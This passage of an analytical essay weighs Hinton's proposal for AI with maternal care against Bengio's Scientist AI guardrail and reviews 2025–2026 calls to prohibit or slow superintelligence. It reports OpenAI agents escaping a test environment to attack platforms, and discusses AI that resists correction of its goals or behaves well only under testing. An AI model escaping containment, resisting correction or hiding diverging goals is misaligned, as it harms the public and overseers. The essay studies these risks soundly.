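He has repeated the idea throughout 2026. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that he argued for giving AI maternal instincts at a summit in New York in late May, and that cognitive scientists disputed the proposal. In the *Atlantic* interview, he said that a more intelligent AI might make people safer if "its main concern is our well-being". On October 20, he said at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife that developers should make AI systems "so they really care about us", and that otherwise "we're toast", according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*.

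Hinton added very little about method to the proposal in those fourteen months. He has described the result he wants and given an analogy for it, but he has not offered a training procedure or a way to measure care. He more or less conceded this in November, when he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that people are "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to share the planet with a superintelligent AI.

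Hinton's most developed argument concerns whether an AI that can rewrite its own code would keep caring about people. Zhao reports that Hinton said in 2025 that most human mothers would not switch off their maternal instincts even if doing so made life easier, and that a caring AI would not switch off its care either. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. An agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so an AI that cared about people would refuse to stop caring, because it would foresee that it might then let them come to harm.

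By the same reasoning, if training instilled a slightly wrong version of care, the AI would defend that version against anyone who tried to correct it. "Most mothers" is also a low standard. If each of 100 independently built systems had a 1% chance of losing its care, the chance that at least one would lose it would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Hinton seems less sure now. At Starmus, he questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition survive such rewriting.

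### Objections from Li, LeCun and Thagard

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection ImageNet helped to launch modern deep learning, opposed Hinton at the same conference. According to Boston Global Forum's *Why AI Needs a Radical Rethink* (2025), she demanded that humans stay in control from the beginning. She wants "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency. She has since said that AI is and will remain a tool that humans control, according to TMTPost's *I believe in humanity, not AI*.

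This is an incomplete reply to Hinton's forecast, because he also doubts that people can stay in control, and Li would need to explain how they could. Her argument is stronger on the question of what people should want. A baby has no say in where the family lives. If Hinton's plan succeeded completely, people would be safe and well looked after, but AI would make the important decisions. Unlike human children, who eventually grow up and take over, people would remain in that position permanently.

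LeCun's response was friendlier. In a LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he called Hinton's idea "a simplified version" of his own "objective-driven AI". Engineers would hardwire such a system to act only to complete objectives people gave it, within built-in limits. LeCun calls these limits guardrails, but they are part of the agent itself, whereas Bengio's guardrail is a separate system. LeCun considers submission to humans and empathy the most important guardrails, and would add many simple ones, such as a rule against running people over.

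This gives a clearer idea than Hinton does of where care would sit in the machine. It also obscures a disagreement, since Hinton thinks submission will not last. The two main limits, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If a hospital's owner orders an agent to hide a mistake from a patient, the agent cannot both obey the owner and act with empathy toward the patient. Engineers would also have to express empathy in a form that software can compute, which is at least as hard as defining harm for Bengio's guardrail.

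The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. TechCentral, which cites him, adds that machines can at best simulate caring, and that there is no guarantee they would keep doing so once incentives change. Whether an AI feels anything does not matter for safety if it reliably acts as a caring parent would. But Thagard's point does weaken the analogy, because mothers are fairly reliable as a result of biology shaped over millions of years, as evolution favoured those whose children survived. An AI has no such history, so its developers would have to find another way to make it reliable.

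### Can training instil care, and could anyone tell?

There is some reason for hope, because human writing is full of affection and self-sacrifice as well as ambition. Training a model to imitate it, which worries Bengio, could therefore also teach the model about care. The difficulty is making this knowledge govern what the model does. Rewarding kind behavior cannot separate an AI that cares about people from one that has only learned that kindness is rewarded. This is Bengio's problem of goals that match in testing and diverge afterwards.

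Testing has the same problem. If an AI behaves caringly in all of 10,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That still allows up to 300 failures in a million decisions, and the estimate applies only if the tests resemble real use. Nobody can safely test the situation that matters most, in which the AI really could take over. Hinton told the *Guardian* that if it does, "you don't get a second chance".

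The baby comparison also fails to support Hinton's proposal, because a baby's cries influence what its mother wants to do, but the baby cannot overrule or stop her. In a world run by AI mothers, people would already have lost control in the usual sense of the term, and Hinton is betting that they would be treated well afterwards. Mothers also put their own children first, whereas an AI that cared for everyone would have to settle conflicts between people. A company or an army might prefer an AI that cared only for its own side.

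### Two technical bets

If Hinton's proposal worked, it would solve problems that Bengio's leaves open. Bengio's guardrail has to judge the plans of agents that may be smarter than it is, whereas an AI that cared about people would use its extra intelligence to help them. It could also defend them against a hostile AI built by someone else, while Scientist AI could only warn them because it takes no actions.

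But the two plans fail differently. If Bengio's Predictor is wrong about some danger, people can retrain it, and a system without goals has no reason to resist, though the agent it was checking may do terrible damage in the meantime. If a superintelligent agent turns out not to care about people, or to care about slightly the wrong thing, it has a reason to resist correction and the means to do so. Bengio's plan is also much easier to examine, because he and his colleagues have published a training method and a theorem whose assumptions others can challenge. Hinton has not yet given enough detail for anyone to show that his plan is wrong.

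For these reasons, Bengio's proposal is the better bet to try first. A working Scientist AI could help researchers study whether an agent's care is real before they gave it any power, and they could also put a guardrail around a caring agent. Hinton's proposal matters most if companies build superintelligent agents before a good enough guardrail exists. Someone would then need to make those agents care about people, and nobody currently knows how to do that.

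## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the 2026 calls to slow down

Neither Bengio's plan nor Hinton's is ready, and the companies training the most capable AI models have not waited. On October 22, 2025, both men signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely.

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, also organised this statement. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated March 27, 2026, but the statement dates from October 2025. Its supporters ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald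 Trump's strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* quotes the reason Bengio gave beside his signature. He wrote that "to safely advance toward superintelligence", scientists must work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, and that the public needs a much stronger say. He evidently thinks people might build superintelligence one day.

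Hinton gave no reason in the announcement, and he does not seem to have explained since how he reconciles signing with his refusal in 2023. His signature fits well with his remark in May 2023 that companies should not scale AI up before they understood whether they could control it, but less well with his belief that competition would prevent them from stopping.

The institute published a poll alongside the statement in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that conclusion, because people who oppose the lack of regulation, or have no opinion, may still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

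### How a conditional prohibition differs from a pause

A pause stops all training above a stated level until a set date, regardless of what has been learned by then. The 2025 signatories wanted to prevent a particular outcome and did not seek to restrict weaker AI. Stuart Russell, who signed both documents, said the 2025 proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures.

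The three kinds of restraint would also delay superintelligence by different amounts. If superintelligence is T years away at the present rate of progress, and progress slows to a fraction r of that rate, superintelligence will take T/r years to arrive. The table assumes that T is two years, that progress is otherwise steady and that everyone complies.

| Measure | What it limits | When it ends | Delay |
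|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | Training above a stated level | On a set date | 6 months |
| Slowdown to 80% of the present rate | The rate of improvement | When those who imposed it lift it | 6 months |
| Slowdown to half the present rate | The rate of improvement | When those who imposed it lift it | 2 years |
| Conditional prohibition | Superintelligence only | When its conditions are met | As long as the conditions take |

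A mild slowdown can therefore delay AI as much as the pause that companies ignored in 2023 would have. Only the conditional prohibition ties the delay to progress on safety. The prohibition could also last forever, because the signatories did not say who would decide whether a consensus was broad enough or public support strong enough.

### Does the narrower demand answer Hinton?

The 2025 proposal partly answers Hinton's objection that people would want AI too much, above all for medicine, to give it up. Companies could keep building AI tools for particular problems in health or energy.

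Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so governments would have to set the limit on training well below that level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, proposes such a limit. Under its draft treaty, governments would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models. Inspectors would track specialised AI chips, and anyone with more than 16 top-end chips in one place, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The treaty would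 also restrict research into better algorithms, because these let developers build more capable models with the same computing power.

In practice, a prohibition strict enough to work would include something close to an indefinite pause on frontier AI development. It would also need the agreement Hinton thought impossible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that if China stopped too but nobody else did, the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

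In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a different problem. Ball argued that preventing superintelligence everywhere would take a global body with practically unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger. Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Others pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating a world authority. Tegmark's reply justifies signing a statement of principle, but a ban on superintelligence fails if one capable country ignores it, whereas a country can ban child labour at home whatever its neighbours do.

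As Mowshowitz observed, the statement's loudest critics when it came out thought superintelligence was many years off, so by their own reckoning the ban would have given up almost nothing in the near term. As superintelligence gets closer, a ban would stop more profitable work, and each country would have more to fear from a rival that cheats. But visible danger, of which there was some in 2026, may also make governments more willing to agree.

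### The incidents of 2026 and Amodei's essay

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment and also broke into other platforms. Similar disclosures followed, including one from Anthropic. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly behaved as the one in July, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Hinton and Bengio take the first concern seriously. On September 28 they joined OpenAI's chief scientist, an Anthropic co-founder and others in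 publishing a paper on whether automated AI research could set off an explosive acceleration. They called the evidence preliminary and said shortages of computing power or data might hold the process back, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu, in *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026).

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises but does not slow the company down. The other two steps would slow development, but they depend on competitors and governments.

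He also says a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because the models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have had little to study. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. In the table's example, gaining an extra year requires slowing progress to two-thirds of its present rate.

This is a good answer to Hinton's old complaint that speed was the wrong question, because time is more useful when researchers know what to do with it. It is less convincing as a judgment on 2023, because the pause letter's signatories also wanted time to set up audits and regulators. That work did not require a deceptive model to study, and those institutions would have been useful in July 2026.

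### Hinton: approve it first, like a medicine

Hinton backed Amodei within two days. In *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, Wood (2026) reports that Hinton told Australia's ABC Radio the warning was sensible. Since nobody knows whether people can control systems smarter than themselves, Hinton said, it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem. In an interview on October 6, he gave Amodei's plan an A and his courage in proposing it an A+. This was a change from 2024, when Hinton had said that slowing AI down was neither feasible nor the main point.

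He still did not favor stopping AI development, though. In the same interview, which Huxiu describes, he said that AI will not stop and that it is too valuable to science, medicine and education to give up. He thought some companies and countries would be willing to slow down and others would not. He prefers to compare regulation to a steering wheel rather than a brake. These views are compatible with calling superintelligence foolish if AI can keep improving without becoming superintelligent, but someone would then have to enforce that limit.

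Hinton wants developers of the most capable AI to get approval before release, as drug companies do. A drug company can't declare its own product safe, but has to gather evidence and submit it to a regulator. He had just attended a closed briefing for US senators where this idea came up, and he left slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried.

The proposal's great merit is that it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the July agents escaped during testing, before there was any release to approve. Hinton said in the interview that a model sitting in a file does nothing, and that the risk begins when a company runs it to test it. An AI regulator would therefore need power over tests, and perhaps over training, much as drug regulators require permission before the first trial in people.

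It would also need to exist soon. Hinton thinks there may be only one or two years left to prepare, and a week later he told the *Guardian* that people have "a couple of years to adapt", as Constantin reports. By comparison, the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

### Bengio: "We need to slow down"

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on September 23, Bengio responded to AI companies that say they are in a race and would slow down if they could. "They can," he said, because the race results from their own choices, but he added that nobody should count on them to do so. He called for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicines, aviation and nuclear energy are, and for compulsory reporting of security incidents. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to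 deploy".

The words "safe to train" close the gap in Hinton's proposal and make Bengio's stricter than it sounds. Bengio told the Council that the companies have no convincing technical solution to the risks they admit to. If he is right, no company could pass the test today, and a regulator who applied it honestly would have to stop the training of any system that might cause large-scale harm. That would be a conditional prohibition covering systems well short of superintelligence.

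He also wants compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would charge more to cover riskier systems, so careful developers would save money. This could work for harms such as a hacked hospital or a failed bank. It can do little about loss of control, since no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe and there might be no survivors to file claims.

Requiring proof to independent experts amounts to a mandatory audit, although Bengio did not use that term in his speech. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also proposed a law with testing and auditing, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. Bengio had not softened his tone by November 24, when CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

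The response at the Security Council bears on the argument that China would never cooperate. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance. Nine days earlier, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). The open refusal thus came from the United States, contrary to what Hinton had predicted in 2023. China's call is only limited evidence that it would cooperate, because a country that is behind gives up little by calling for shared rules. Letting inspectors in is the hard part. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting incidents, according to Amodei's November essay.

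Bengio went further in an open letter to AI researchers on October 8, which the news site Transformer published as *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). "We need to slow down," he wrote. "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable." Taken literally, the second sentence would also rule out a slowdown, because slower progress towards a dangerous system still carries some risk.

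In the letter he rejects the claim that America must build self-improving AI before China does, and each company's claim that it must do so before its less scrupulous competitors, because neither country nor any company is prepared to build such AI safely. This is a strong reply if the main danger is loss of control, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control. It does less to reassure those who fear that China will control its AI and use it against others, a fear that is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause.

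Bengio also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies ask for rules, so he appeals to the companies' staff. He admits that people inside have information and resources that outsiders lack, and says he does not judge those who stay. But he thinks safety work there does too little to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He concludes that anyone who puts safety first should leave.

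Skilled researchers are scarce, so a large exodus might slow a company down. But if only a few leave, that could make things worse by removing the people most likely to object to a reckless training run or report it. Bengio also has an interest in researchers leaving, because he tells his readers that LawZero needs "time, and people like you". That doesn't make him wrong, but his advice is more persuasive for a researcher whose warnings the company already ignores than for one who can still delay a launch.

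### The October letter on containment

Five days later Bengio and Hinton were among about 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed a more modest request. It called for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually be public. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories want developers to keep advanced models cut off from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. They consider voluntary promises inadequate. In September six American companies had signed a White House safety accord with no formal means of enforcement.

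David Lie, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped draft the letter, said the group consulted both AI and security researchers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" with wider powers, including over the release of models (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

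Yann LeCun did not sign the letter. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures and does not see them as a sign of existential risk. But containment standards and incident registers are meant to prevent engineering failures, and aviation has used both for decades, so people can support the letter without sharing Hinton's fears. The letter also covers the testing stage, which approval before release would miss. Its measures alone would not slow capability gains much, except where a company had to wait for a secure place to test its next model.

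### Too little, or too much?

David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and Mila, welcomes the calls to slow down but thinks they fall far short. "We need to stop building more powerful AI now," he said in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). He wants an immediate international moratorium with no end date.

Krueger is right that a slowdown only helps if researchers solve the control problem in the time it adds. If superintelligence is two years away, a two-year slowdown is enough for a problem that takes three years to solve, but not for one that takes twenty. The best reply to him is that people could use the extra years to arrange a moratorium. That would need inspectors, incident reports and a way to count chips, and governments have hardly begun to build any of this. Evaluators inside the companies and a containment body would be a start, and companies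 and governments might accept them now. Krueger can fairly answer that companies may accept these small concessions and then resist a moratorium.

The most serious argument on the other side is that delay costs lives. Amodei, who wants to slow down anyway, states it well. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that slowing AI for a year postponed such cures by a year, at a cost of 10 million lives, roughly the number of people who die of cancer annually. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

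10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

Hinton puts the total risk at 10% to 20%, so on his figures the delay would need to remove only about a hundredth of that risk. The delay would probably also do less harm than the calculation assumes, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models, and cures have to wait for laboratory work and clinical trials anyway. But the calculation assumes that the slowdown makes AI safer. If careful companies slowed down while careless ones carried on, patients would wait longer and nobody would be any safer, which is why both men now emphasize rules that bind every developer.
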